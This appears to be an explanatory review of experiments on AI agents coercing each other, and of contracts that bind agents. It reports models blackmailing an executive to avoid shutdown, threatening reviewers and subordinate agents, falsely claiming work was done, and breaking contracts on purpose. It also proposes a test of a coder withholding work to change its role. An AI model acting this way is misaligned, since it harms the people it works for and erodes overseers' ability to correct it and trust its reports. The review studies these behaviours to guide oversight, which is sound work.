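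The higher figure may partly reflect other differences between the influencers that chose to threaten and those that did not. Another method divides the instruction's effect on approval by the increase in attempts it caused. If an instruction raised approval by 6 points and led 60 per cent of agents to make threats, each attempt would account for 10 points, provided the instruction affected approval only through threats. For coercion, this method gave 9.5 points, or about 6 after Smith and colleagues allowed for the instruction also affecting approval in other ways.

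Assigning coercion raised approval by 13.9 points in the code review and 8.6 in the methodology review, but had no detectable effect in the data-protection review. This is surprising because the researchers expected pressure to matter most where a reviewer could use its judgement. The data-protection reviewer had the most room to do so, while the code reviewer's policy ruled out arguments from urgency or business pressure. This may be because the coercion instructions in the code and methodology reviews gave the influencer an extra role, such as release lead, to justify its tools. If the influencer mentioned that role, some reviewers may have deferred to its authority, as the lower-ranking agents did in the study of bosses and subordinates.

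The six models that acted as influencers differed greatly in how often they made threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every coercion conversation in the reviews. In 64 to 91 per cent of these conversations, depending on the model, they used a tool that put a named person at greater risk of harm. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never expressed a threat. Each used a punitive tool in about a quarter of its conversations, but only in the code review, and almost always to record that the review was blocking the release. Smith and colleagues consider this routine step ambiguous at most.

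### Why an approval after a threat proves little

A reviewer may approve a request after a threat for reasons other than the threat. Baseline conversations ended at the reviewer's first decision, whereas an influencer instructed to use coercion could try again after a rejection. Part of the increase in approvals may therefore come from the reviewer having more chances to approve.

The influencers also rarely used threats alone. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7 per cent came at the reviewer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. Forty-two per cent of the coercion conversations contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade fabrication. The reviewers could have been responding to the arguments or the false claims.

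The models that threatened most often did not win the most approvals, which suggests that threats were not the main reason models won approval. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98 per cent of its conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in almost none, yet both won approval in 18 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in all of their conversations and won approval in only 13 and 12 per cent, respectively.

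The reviewers' explanations also suggest that the threats did not sway them. In the messages that granted approval, 71 sentences mentioned the threats or their consequences, and none gave them as a reason for approving. This does not rule out an effect, since a reviewer might give in to a threat and cite an argument to save face, as people and states do. To separate the effect of the threat from that of the argument, researchers would have to show reviewers the same argument with and without the threat.

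Reviewers were more direct when they rejected a request after a threat. They named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on their assessment, even when the influencer had put a named person at risk. In 13 per cent of its rejections, Sonnet 4.6 added that giving in would itself be a failure. But these reviewers often believed false claims, so a firm whose payment-page reviewer resists threats still has to test whether the reviewer checks the coder's claims.

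The settings favoured the influencer in some ways. Few firms would let a coder file binding complaints against its own reviewer, and Smith and colleagues concede that their coercion tests assume badly designed oversight. They asked six people with relevant experience about the data-protection review. The six found the pressure on the reviewer realistic but doubted that anyone would knowingly submit a feature that broke the rules.

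### Threats over a meeting time

In the scheduling negotiation, neither assistant had authority over the other. Each acted for a team leader and saw only that leader's calendar. Each leader's preferred slot clashed with one of the other's commitments, and only one slot was acceptable to both. In baseline runs, the assistants always reached a deal and settled on an acceptable slot 96.8 per cent of the time.

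With the coercion instruction, the influencer could add a review of the other leader's cooperation to that leader's professional record, or report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get it suspended. The influencer won its preferred meeting slot in 53.5 per cent of runs, but 44.7 per cent ended without a meeting. The result depended heavily on the target.

| Target | Threats: preferred slot | Threats: no deal | Persuasion: preferred slot | Persuasion: no deal |
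|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% | 1% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% | 47% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73% | 26% | 62% | 19% |

Smith and colleagues scored the preferred slot as 1, an acceptable slot as 0.5, and a costly slot or no deal as 0. An influencer that could have had an acceptable slot therefore gains by holding out only if it wins its preferred slot more than half the time. Influencers that used threats did so against Gemma and GPT-5.4-mini, but won it far less than half the time against Sonnet 4.6. On average, threats raised the influencer's score only from 0.51 in the baseline to 0.54, whereas deception raised it to 0.78.

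These figures do not separate the effect of threats from the effect of stubbornness. The coercion instruction forbade the influencer to concede or suggest another slot, while the persuasion instruction let it move if something important changed. An agent that simply refused to move, with no tools, might have done as well against the two weaker targets. The coercion runs also stopped after eight messages by mistake, while the others could continue to twelve. Every coercion run without a deal reached that eight-message limit, so some might have produced a deal with more time. Smith and colleagues therefore regard the measured effect of coercion as a minimum.

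### Managers that threaten a subordinate

The influencers in those experiments were told to make threats. Manager Coercion Bench (2026), a test by the research group Compassion in Machine Learning, measures whether models threaten another agent without being told to. The model under test works at a fictional analytics company and needs a small piece of work that only one other agent, Atlas, can supply. Atlas politely declines every time, even though it faces decommissioning if it doesn't perform. The model can write to Atlas again, report that the work is done, or report failure.

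The scale used to measure pressure had nine levels, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence. Six models each did ten office tasks three times, giving 30 conversations per model in each version of the test. In the default version, the model was a coordinator with no stated authority over Atlas, and it labelled its own messages with the level of pressure.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of 60 conversations, in a later replication, and otherwise at most rephrased the request. GPT-5.2 went from moderate pressure to threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini escalated steadily. DeepSeek made threats in nearly every conversation but sometimes returned to polite requests afterwards.

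Atlas normally ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the Claude models were usually dealing with another Claude model. Leniency towards it could explain part of the difference between developers' models. Smith and colleagues' results make that less likely, because their Claude influencers rarely threatened targets from other developers either.

Authority made threats more common. In versions that hid the ladder of pressure levels, the four models from other developers threatened Atlas's existence in 109 of 240 conversations as peers and in 166 of 240 as managers. As peers, they made such threats less often than in the default version, where they could see the ladder. Seeing the ladder may have prompted some of the threats, though other differences between the versions could have contributed.

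Some of these messages may also have been closer to warnings than threats. If Atlas really does face decommissioning for refusing, a peer with no power to shut it down is stating a fact by mentioning this, while a manager that could order the shutdown would be making a threat in the full sense. The experiment cannot show whether either kind of message works, because Atlas declined whatever the model wrote.

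The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Only DeepSeek's reasoning was fully visible, and in it the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a peer. It tended to make the strongest threats in those conversations, so awareness of the test may have encouraged threats. However, it made threats almost as often under the peer framing, when it recognised the test less often.

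In the test, letting Grok and Gemini report failure nearly eliminated their false claims of success but did not stop them threatening Atlas. Without that option, each falsely claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that the work was done. With it, Grok never did so and Gemini did so once. A firm could therefore reduce false reports from its coordinator by letting it report failure, but would need another way to stop it threatening the coder.

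### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In Manager Coercion Bench, a model put pressure on a peer or a subordinate. Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" tested whether a model would threaten a person above it. The model played Alex, an agent that managed a fictional company's email. Alex read in the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the best-known version, the prompt also told Alex to promote American interests, a goal its replacement would not share.

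Anthropic tested 16 models on this version and calculated each rate from 100 samples. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Among the lowest rates were 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 9 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Llama 4 Maverick attempted no blackmail until Anthropic made a small addition to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12 per cent.

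In other versions, either the planned replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. The researchers found no harmful behaviour when both were absent. Alex's threat therefore served an aim and was not just an error that looked like a threat. Alex also used it to try to change the terms on which the company employed it, by demanding that the executive cancel the shutdown.

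The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail seem like the only option. Emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above him was available. The rates therefore show how models behaved under those conditions, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. In a separate experiment, Claude blackmailed more often when it said it believed the situation was real. Awareness of being tested seems to have discouraged threats here, whereas it may have encouraged them in DeepSeek.

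Alex's threat was also weakened by the fact that Alex could not send emails once it was shut down. The executive had reason to fear exposure after the shutdown only if Alex had already arranged it, though he could still fear what Alex might do beforehand. The study counted attempts but did not measure whether a real executive would have given in.

### Threats to cut off a customer

The study's rates are mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced most of the models it tested. Some newer evidence comes from an Andon Labs simulation in which models run competing vending-machine businesses. Andon Labs tells each agent in the prompt that only the most profitable will continue after a year. The agents can email one another, but the prompt doesn't suggest that they threaten anyone.

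Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an early version of the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate the customer's prices. This threat resembles hold-up more than any other in these studies, and it shows that a model can create bargaining power it did not have at the start.

This is one reported episode, and Andon Labs did not test the final version of the model. In its own tests, Anthropic found the final version somewhat more considerate of others, but those tests generally did not have several agents working on long tasks.

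The conduct has not declined steadily in newer Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than in earlier models and no sign of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that some of it returned in Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then control its prices, and lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. A false bid exaggerates the buyer's disagreement payoff, but it doesn't threaten to withhold anything the buyer has promised.

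### Threats that researchers wrote in advance

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested threats in a simulated fishery and two similar settings. Each round, four agents talked, then decided how much of a shared resource to take. One agent followed a plan for uncooperative behaviour, and threatening the others was one of six types. Before the simulation began, a model generated several plans that specified a message and a catch for each turn. The method then removed plans that didn't fit the intended behaviour, chose the most effective of the rest and adjusted it after every turn. The agent received the plan in its prompt.

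With GPT-4.1-mini, the fishery survived all 12 rounds when everyone cooperated. It collapsed sooner under the threat plan than under the plans for deception and punishment, but later than under those for greed and for moving first. The experiment shows that a scripted agent can damage a group, but it provides no evidence that the agent would have chosen to threaten. The main measures concern the state of the resource, so they don't show whether the other agents made concessions.

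The damage also depended on the planning. Plans straight from the generator reduced a combined measure of the group's health to 51.1 per cent of the cooperative level. Choosing among the plans by their likely effect reduced it to 27 per cent, and removing unsuitable ones reduced it to 23 per cent. A firm would learn little from these figures about how its own agents behave, because its agents have no such script.

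### Using bargaining power without a threat

An agent can exploit a dependent counterpart without threatening it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else had any use for it. Without a contract, the buyer then named a price that the seller could only accept or refuse.

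In 288 games without a contract, no AI seller adapted the product, whereas sellers in 41.5 per cent of pairs did so in an earlier experiment with people. The AI sellers had good reason for caution, because when the researchers told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the product, none offered more than $1,000 for something worth $22,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not make buyers more generous or sellers more willing to invest.

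The buyers did not need to threaten anyone, because the rules let them make the seller a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A firm that searches its agents' messages for threats could therefore miss a coordinator that pays a dependent specialist almost nothing, and might notice only that the specialist had stopped investing in the work. Weaker models were worse at exploiting take-it-or-leave-it offers. In a related game where the buyer made the investment and set the price, GPT-5.6 Luna often offered far more than the seller would have accepted, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always offered the minimum.

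### What the threats were for

The table classifies the experiments by the origin of the threat, its direction in the hierarchy, and what the threatener wanted.

| Evidence | Prompted or spontaneous | Direction | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, reviews | Prompted | Up, from submitter to reviewer | Approval |
| Smith and colleagues, scheduling | Prompted | Across | Better terms |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | Spontaneous | Across or down, depending on the version | Obedience |
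| Anthropic, email agent | Spontaneous, with other options closed | Up, to a human executive | Better terms, by avoiding replacement |
| Anthropic, vending simulation | Spontaneous, under pressure to make a profit | Across | Better terms |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Scripted | Across | A larger share of the resource |

The email agent, Alex, and the early version of Mythos Preview come closest to an agent that uses a threat to change its own terms. Alex used a secret about someone above it to threaten him and keep its place. The early Mythos Preview threatened to withhold something the other side needed, but its target was a competitor with no control over its role. A coder that held back its work until the coordinator changed its role would be withholding something needed from the one who controls that role.

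A targeted search of recent preprints found no experiment on that combination, though a single search may have missed one. Two related studies cover it only partly. In an exchange in *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for three employees divided up tasks. One agent kept claiming the task it wanted, although it could have done the other, but the exchange doesn't show it threatening to stop work.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, adapted a checklist of harmful conduct by employees to AI agents. They kept unauthorised disclosure, destructive acts and poor-quality work, but left out withdrawal on the grounds that attendance and working hours require a physical presence. However, an agent can also withdraw without being late or absent, for example if a coder finishes its tests and refuses to hand them over.

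### A direct test

The team that builds the payment page could provide the missing test. The coder's goal is to get its module into the shared codebase by a deadline, but its current role requires the reviewer's approval for every change. It might seek permission to add code without review, which would change its role. The coder's instructions should not mention threats or bargaining, and it should have an honest way to report that it is stuck.

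The researchers then vary two conditions independently. In half the runs, shared notes make the coder easy to replace, and in the other half it is hard to replace. In half of each group, the coordinator has the authority to waive the review. The coder must know which conditions apply, because it cannot respond to bargaining power it does not know it has. If the coder withholds work, the pattern across the four groups helps identify the cause.

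| Explanation | Effect of making the coder costly to replace | Effect of letting the coordinator waive the review |
|---|---|---|
| Error | None | None |
| Shirking | May increase, as dismissal is less likely | None |
| Principled refusal | None | None, as the objectionable task remains |
| Threat to change its role | Increases if the coordinator can concede | Increases if the coder is costly to replace |

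Threats are likely to be most common when the coder is hard to replace and the coordinator can waive the review. The researchers would count a threat only if the coder refuses to deliver its work unless the review is waived, even though it could deliver without the waiver. To check that it could, they can confirm that the finished work exists or see whether a fresh copy of the coder can complete the same task under the same limits.

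Researchers should also randomise the coordinator's reply. If the coordinator refuses, they can see whether the coder carries out its threat or hands over the work. If it agrees, they can see whether the coder delivers or asks for more. Running several tasks in a row would show whether coders that have won a concession make further demands.

The researchers could then measure whether threats work by saving a conversation just before the coordinator replies and running it twice, once with the coder's full message and once without the sentence containing the threat. The coordinator would see the same arguments and have the same number of chances to concede, so any difference in concessions would be due to the threat. Smith and colleagues' comparison could not establish that cause.

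The episode with Mythos Preview suggests also measuring how much the coder chooses to write in the shared notes before any dispute. If it writes less when it knows that the coordinator can waive the review, it may be making itself harder to replace. The experiment could also compare a replacement that is a copy of the coder with one that is a different model, which would show whether the coder's demands depend on how likely its replacement is to refuse as well.

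The researchers should hold the other influences on the coder constant. Luo and colleagues found that unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5 per cent of cases to 60.1 per cent when two of three influences (a supervisor's pressure, bad advice from colleagues and hostile memories) were present. A coder that had read a colleague's complaints might make threats for reasons unrelated to its bargaining power. The researchers should also record any sign that the coder recognises that it is being tested, since this recognition seems to have had opposite effects in the blackmail study and Manager Coercion Bench.

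The researchers would need about 140 runs in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in threats from 5 to 15 per cent. Rarer threats would require more runs. Even if none appeared in 300 runs, the true rate under those conditions could be as high as about 1 per cent, which would matter to a firm that runs thousands of coders a day.

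## Contracts that bind agents to their terms

A coding agent can withhold finished tests to get its review waived, partly because nobody agreed in advance on the consequences. A contract can set those consequences. Contracts between AI agents range from a promise in a chat to a program that transfers credits when a file arrives. Their terms can cover actions, outcomes, transfers, resources and exit, and each kind of term requires a different check.

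| Kind of term | Example for the coder | What someone must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Run every test before submitting | What the coder did |
| Outcome | Deliver a module that takes payments correctly | How well the module works |
| Transfer | Lose 5 credits for each day of delay | The delivery date |
| Resource limit | Use no more than 50,000 tokens | Usage so far |
| Exit | Pay 12 credits to hand the task back | That the coder has left |

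Software that controls the credits and the computing time can enforce the last three with little judgement. The first two usually need someone to read the logs or assess the work, and that reviewer may be another agent with its own interests.

### Contracts between reinforcement learners

Earlier work on such contracts used reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied games such as Cleanup, in which agents are rewarded for eating apples that grow only near a clean river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others and the apples stop growing.

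The proposed solution lets one agent offer the others a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, such as a payment for each piece of waste removed. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Agents can still act as they like afterwards, but the contract changes their rewards. The transfers always add up to zero, so the contract creates no reward.

They illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other does, so both defect. Under the contract, a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator, so if only one defects, both get −1.5. The defector would have got −1 by cooperating, and the cooperator would have got −2 by defecting, so cooperating is now better whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 would have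 the same effect, because an agent gains 1 by defecting. Both agents accept the contract because it raises each one's payoff from −2 to −1.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that in any game where the agents can see everything relevant, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward if the agents have a wide enough choice of contracts. The proof requires a contract that can penalise every departure from the best joint plan, so the actions or their results must reveal who departed from it. It also assumes that the penalty is taken directly from the agent's reward. The agents therefore can't break a contract, because each maximises a reward that already includes the contract's penalties.

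The total may be as high as possible, but the proposer keeps all the gains because it can offer terms that leave the others no better off than without a contract, much as the buyers did in Yao and colleagues' hold-up games. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve this, because an agent may then use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting someone else's, and the total can fall. A firm that lets its coordinator draft every contract therefore gives it bargaining power too.

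The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In the more complex games, a training method designed for contracts nearly always achieved at least as much total reward as a single controller acting for the whole group. However, the researchers wrote the contracts by hand and left only one number open, which in Cleanup was the payment per piece of waste, between 0 and 0.2.

Contracts that specify actions are harder to write than contracts that specify transfers. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agent would have to state which action contracts it would accept for every combination of actions in every possible situation. A contract over transfers avoids this by letting the agent choose its own actions.

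### Contracts that language models negotiate

Language models can negotiate terms that nobody wrote in advance. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in CT-Bench, a two-player board game. Each player crosses a four-by-four board to a goal and gives up a chip of the same colour for every square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

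The 80 boards differ in how much the players need each other. On 20 boards, both can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player can't, which gives red the stronger bargaining position.

In the main version, players promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to do so. Each of six models played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often they failed to keep a promise, by choice or for lack of chips, and their joint score as a share of the maximum.

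| Model | Promises not honoured | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 66% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 84% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 52% |

The model that was worst at keeping promises also had the lowest score, but Llama Scout broke more than half its promises and still scored higher than GPT-4.1. Keeping promises is therefore only part of playing well. A player must also find a route and make the right deals.

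Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in up to eight turns. They compared three forms:

- **Coded trades.** A judge model turns the agreement into a list of squares that each player will pay for. Once both accept the list, software transfers the chips automatically. A player that has run out of chips when a payment falls due gets a score of zero.
- **Trades in ordinary language.** The agreement remains a conversation. Before each move, the judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
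- **Coded points.** The players agree to transfer up to 20 points when one of them reaches the goal, and software adjusts the scores at the end.

Coded trades raised the average joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79 per cent of the time with coded trades and 61 per cent of the time without a contract. Ordinary-language contracts did worse than no contract, with both players finishing 46 per cent of the time.

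Both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, so poor drafting doesn't explain the difference. The players together needed four chips from each other, so they had to make further deals during play. Under ordinary-language contracts, they proposed 1.4 such deals per game, compared with 3.0 under coded trades, and accepted half as many as they did under coded trades. When they refused a deal, they cited the contract as a reason in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent under coded trades. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the looser contract and saw less need for further deals. A coordinator and a coder could make the same mistake if they treat a vague agreement to "cover testing" as settling who writes each test.

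On the boards where red was stronger, coded trades raised blue's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change red's. In 49 per cent of these contracts, both players paid for the same number of squares, despite red's stronger position. Contracts over points were often far more lopsided, and in 39 per cent of them only one player stood to receive any points. When red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer over points, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Points may be easier to bargain over because a player can see what they are worth without planning a new route.

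The models in this study are now fairly old. Five of the six played each board only once under each form of contract, while GPT-4.1 played each board five times under each form. Players could not renegotiate a contract during the game, so the study does not show whether a player would threaten to abandon one.

### The same agreements without automatic enforcement

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) removed the automatic enforcement and used newer models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier agree on a written catering contract that sets prices, deliveries and payments, then carry it out over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production. Ingredient prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. Nothing makes either side pay or deliver, and they can't talk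 or renegotiate after signing.

Sajja and Zimmermann treat a contract as a limit on what the parties may do. In their benchmark, a plan complies if it would satisfy the terms at least 95 per cent of the time. This allows for bad luck, such as a supplier losing its ingredients despite a sound plan. They also programmed a partner that kept to the contract until the other side broke it.

All three models often broke the contract with this cooperative partner. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 did so in 42 per cent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a program designed to comply. GPT-5.6 Sol was worst as a customer, breaking the contract in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the final payment after all the goods had arrived. It earned about 6 per cent more than the compliant program.

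These breaches remained about as common when the terms were easier to satisfy, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of suppliers'. The difference is plausible, since a customer decides whether to pay, whereas a supplier's compliance also depends on its deliveries.

A customer that withholds the last payment isn't making a threat, since it demands nothing. It isn't clearly departing from its role either. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own profit, so a customer that broke the contract was doing what its principal had asked. When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would meet the same partner again, breaches fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. The models also earned less, and suppliers that received both messages earned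 much less than the compliant program.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not measure the effect of enforcement. But the withheld payments show that enforcement would matter once the goods have arrived, when a customer that cares only about profit has no reason to pay. A firm could remove this choice by having the customer deposit the final payment at the start and using software to release it on delivery. Coded trades in CT-Bench are similar, except that the player keeps its chips until payment is due and can run out of them.

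### Paying for results when effort is hidden

A deposit doesn't help if the coordinator can't tell how well the coder worked, but the coordinator can still link payment to the result. Suppose the payment module is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Careful testing costs the coder 12 and gives a 90 per cent chance of success, while quick testing costs 3 and gives a 60 per cent chance. The coordinator sees only whether the module works, so it offers the coder a share α of the value. Economists call this a linear contract because the payment rises in proportion to the result.

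Two conditions must hold for the coder to accept and work carefully. The incentive constraint requires careful testing to pay at least as well as quick testing:

90α − 12 ≥ 60α − 3, so α ≥ 0.3.

The participation constraint requires the contract to pay at least as well as refusing it. If the coder would get nothing elsewhere,

90α − 12 ≥ 0, so α ≥ 0.13.

The coordinator has to satisfy both constraints, so it offers a share of 0.3. The coder then expects to gain 15, and the coordinator keeps 63. If the coordinator offered a share of 0.05, just enough for quick testing, it would keep only 57. The coder gains 15 because the coordinator can't watch it test. If the coordinator could, the coder would accept much less. If the coder could earn 24 elsewhere, that outside option would determine its share, because the participation constraint would require 0.4.

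An AI contractor can hide its choice of model as well as its effort. For example, a company that supplies a coding agent may run a cheap model and keep the savings. Charging for each token doesn't prevent this, and it also rewards needlessly long reasoning. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) work out what a linear contract can achieve when the agent secretly chooses both a model and the number of tokens to use.

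They assume that accuracy rises quickly with the first useful tokens and then levels off. If a model can reach at most M per cent, and k measures how fast it gets there, its accuracy after x tokens is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

With a share α and a cost of c per token, the agent's payoff is αq − cx. It keeps spending until the last token adds as much to its share as it costs, which happens when αMk·e^(−kx) = c. Solving for x gives

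x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk).

If the agent's share α is below τ, even the first token costs the agent more than it earns. Above τ, accuracy is M(1 − τ/α), so the principal keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). With only one model available, this amount is largest when α = √τ. Some models use a number of tokens before they produce any correct answers, which adds a fixed cost. The agent then participates only if its share is high enough to cover that cost.

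When the agent can choose between a cheap model and a better but more expensive one, it compares its best payoff from each. At low shares, the cheap model usually gives the higher payoff. As the share rises, the agent gains more from extra accuracy, and at some threshold it switches to the better model. Sreenivas and Larson estimated this threshold for two small Llama models on mathematics problems. The smaller model could reach 50 per cent accuracy, and the larger could reach 82 per cent at four times the cost per token. The predicted threshold was a share of 0.367, while a learning algorithm that chose models by trial and error switched at 0.409.

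Putting their estimates into the formulas shows why this matters to the principal.

| Agent's share | Model the agent uses | Accuracy | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| 0.36 | Smaller | 47% | 30 |
| 0.37 | Larger | 70% | 45 |

A principal that raises the agent's share gradually could conclude that higher pay is a waste, because the principal's return falls until just before the agent switches to the better model. In another pairing, the better model needed so many tokens before it produced correct answers that the agent would not have switched even for the whole value of the output. The learning algorithm always chose the cheap model in that pairing, as the theory predicts.

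The theory assumes that the principal can check quality for free. For the payment module, the principal would need a reliable reviewer, which may itself need an incentive to check carefully. The algorithms in the main experiments received the agent's payoff as their reward. When Sreenivas and Larson instead prompted a stronger language model to choose, its choice of model was broadly consistent with the theory, but its token budget was not. Linear contracts are therefore better suited to a company that is paid for its agent's work than to an agent with no use for money.

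### Limits on what an agent can use

Resource limits can work even if the agent doesn't care about payment. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) give the example of a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

The contract has seven parts: the input, the required output, the tools the agent may use, its resource budget, its time limit, the criteria for success, and the events that end the contract. Software tracks usage and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. A coordinator can issue smaller contracts to other agents, but their combined budgets can't exceed its own. If the coordinator has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10,000 in reserve, it can give the coder 60,000 and the reviewer 30,000. To give either agent more, it has to take tokens from the other or from the reserve.

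The software cannot enforce a token budget exactly because a call's token count is available only after the call finishes. It can refuse the next call, but one long call can exceed the budget. In an experiment with 50 research tasks, one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it.

Another experiment had a coder agent and a reviewer agent work on 70 programming problems. Under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, they used an average of 3,461 tokens. Without the contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds, and used an average of 34,606. They solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with the contract and 60 per cent without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality. Under the contract, the agents also received running updates on their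 budget. Since their average use was far below 50,000 tokens, the updates and the limit on rounds may have saved more tokens than the token limit did.

Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10 to 15 per cent of the total tokens in reserve and adding any that agents don't use. A coordinator that controls this reserve can offer extra tokens to a coder that threatens to stop work. A firm worried about such threats could require approval from outside the team before anyone draws on the reserve.

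### Leaving for a price

Sometimes both sides would be better off if an agent could leave a contract. A contingency contract tries to list the circumstances that permit this, but Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, see three problems with it. The parties may not foresee every relevant event. The list can become unmanageably long, because events may matter in combination. And if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about it.

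Their alternative is a levelled commitment contract, which lets either party leave for any reason by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. A penalty of zero lets the parties leave freely at any time, and a very high one binds them completely. Because any reason is allowed, nobody has to verify why an agent wants to leave.

Suppose a coder from another company earns 10 on its current task. If the coder left, the coordinator would lose 12, after subtracting the fee it would no longer pay. Another firm then offers the coder 18. The coder would receive 18 minus the penalty for leaving, so it leaves if the penalty is below 8. A penalty of 12, equal to the coordinator's loss, keeps the coder on the task unless it receives an offer above 22.

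| Penalty | Offer needed to leave | With an offer of 18 | With an offer of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 15 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 12 | Above 22 | Stays | Leaves |
| 20 | Above 30 | Stays | Stays |

The penalty of 12 equals the coordinator's loss, so the coder leaves only when it gains more than the coordinator loses. With an offer of 18, the coder would gain 8 by leaving, which is less than the penalty, so it stays. With an offer of 25, it would gain 15, so it leaves, pays the penalty and is still 3 better off, and the penalty covers the coordinator's loss. If the penalty were 5, the coder would accept the offer of 18, even though the coordinator would lose more than the coder gained. If it were 20, the coder would refuse the offer of 25, even though leaving would be better overall.

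A known penalty for quitting also makes a threat to quit weaker. If the penalty covers the coordinator's full loss, the coordinator doesn't need to offer a concession to keep the coder. A coder could still exploit a penalty that is too low, because the coordinator would concede something to avoid the loss the penalty doesn't cover.

The calculation is more complicated when both sides can leave. If the coordinator leaves first, the coder pays nothing and collects a penalty. Suppose the coordinator would also have to pay 12, and the coder's offer of 25 will stay open. The coder gets 13 by leaving now. If it waits, it gets 37 if the coordinator leaves and 10 otherwise, so waiting is better if the chance of the coordinator leaving is more than one in nine. The coordinator may be waiting for the same reason, so the contract can continue even though both would rather end it.

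Sandholm and Lesser work through a case in which the buyer pays a contractor 52.5 and must pay a penalty of 30 to leave. The contractor's own penalty is 20, and it must decide first. The buyer will leave if it finds someone to do the work for less than 22.5, which has a 22.5 per cent chance of happening. If the contractor ignored this chance, it would leave for any offer above 72.5. But if it stays, it has a 22.5 per cent chance of getting its outside offer y plus 30, and otherwise gets 52.5. It therefore leaves only if

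y − 20 > 0.225(y + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which means that y must be above about 87. The contractor turns down any offer between 72.5 and 87, although it would accept if it expected the buyer to stay.

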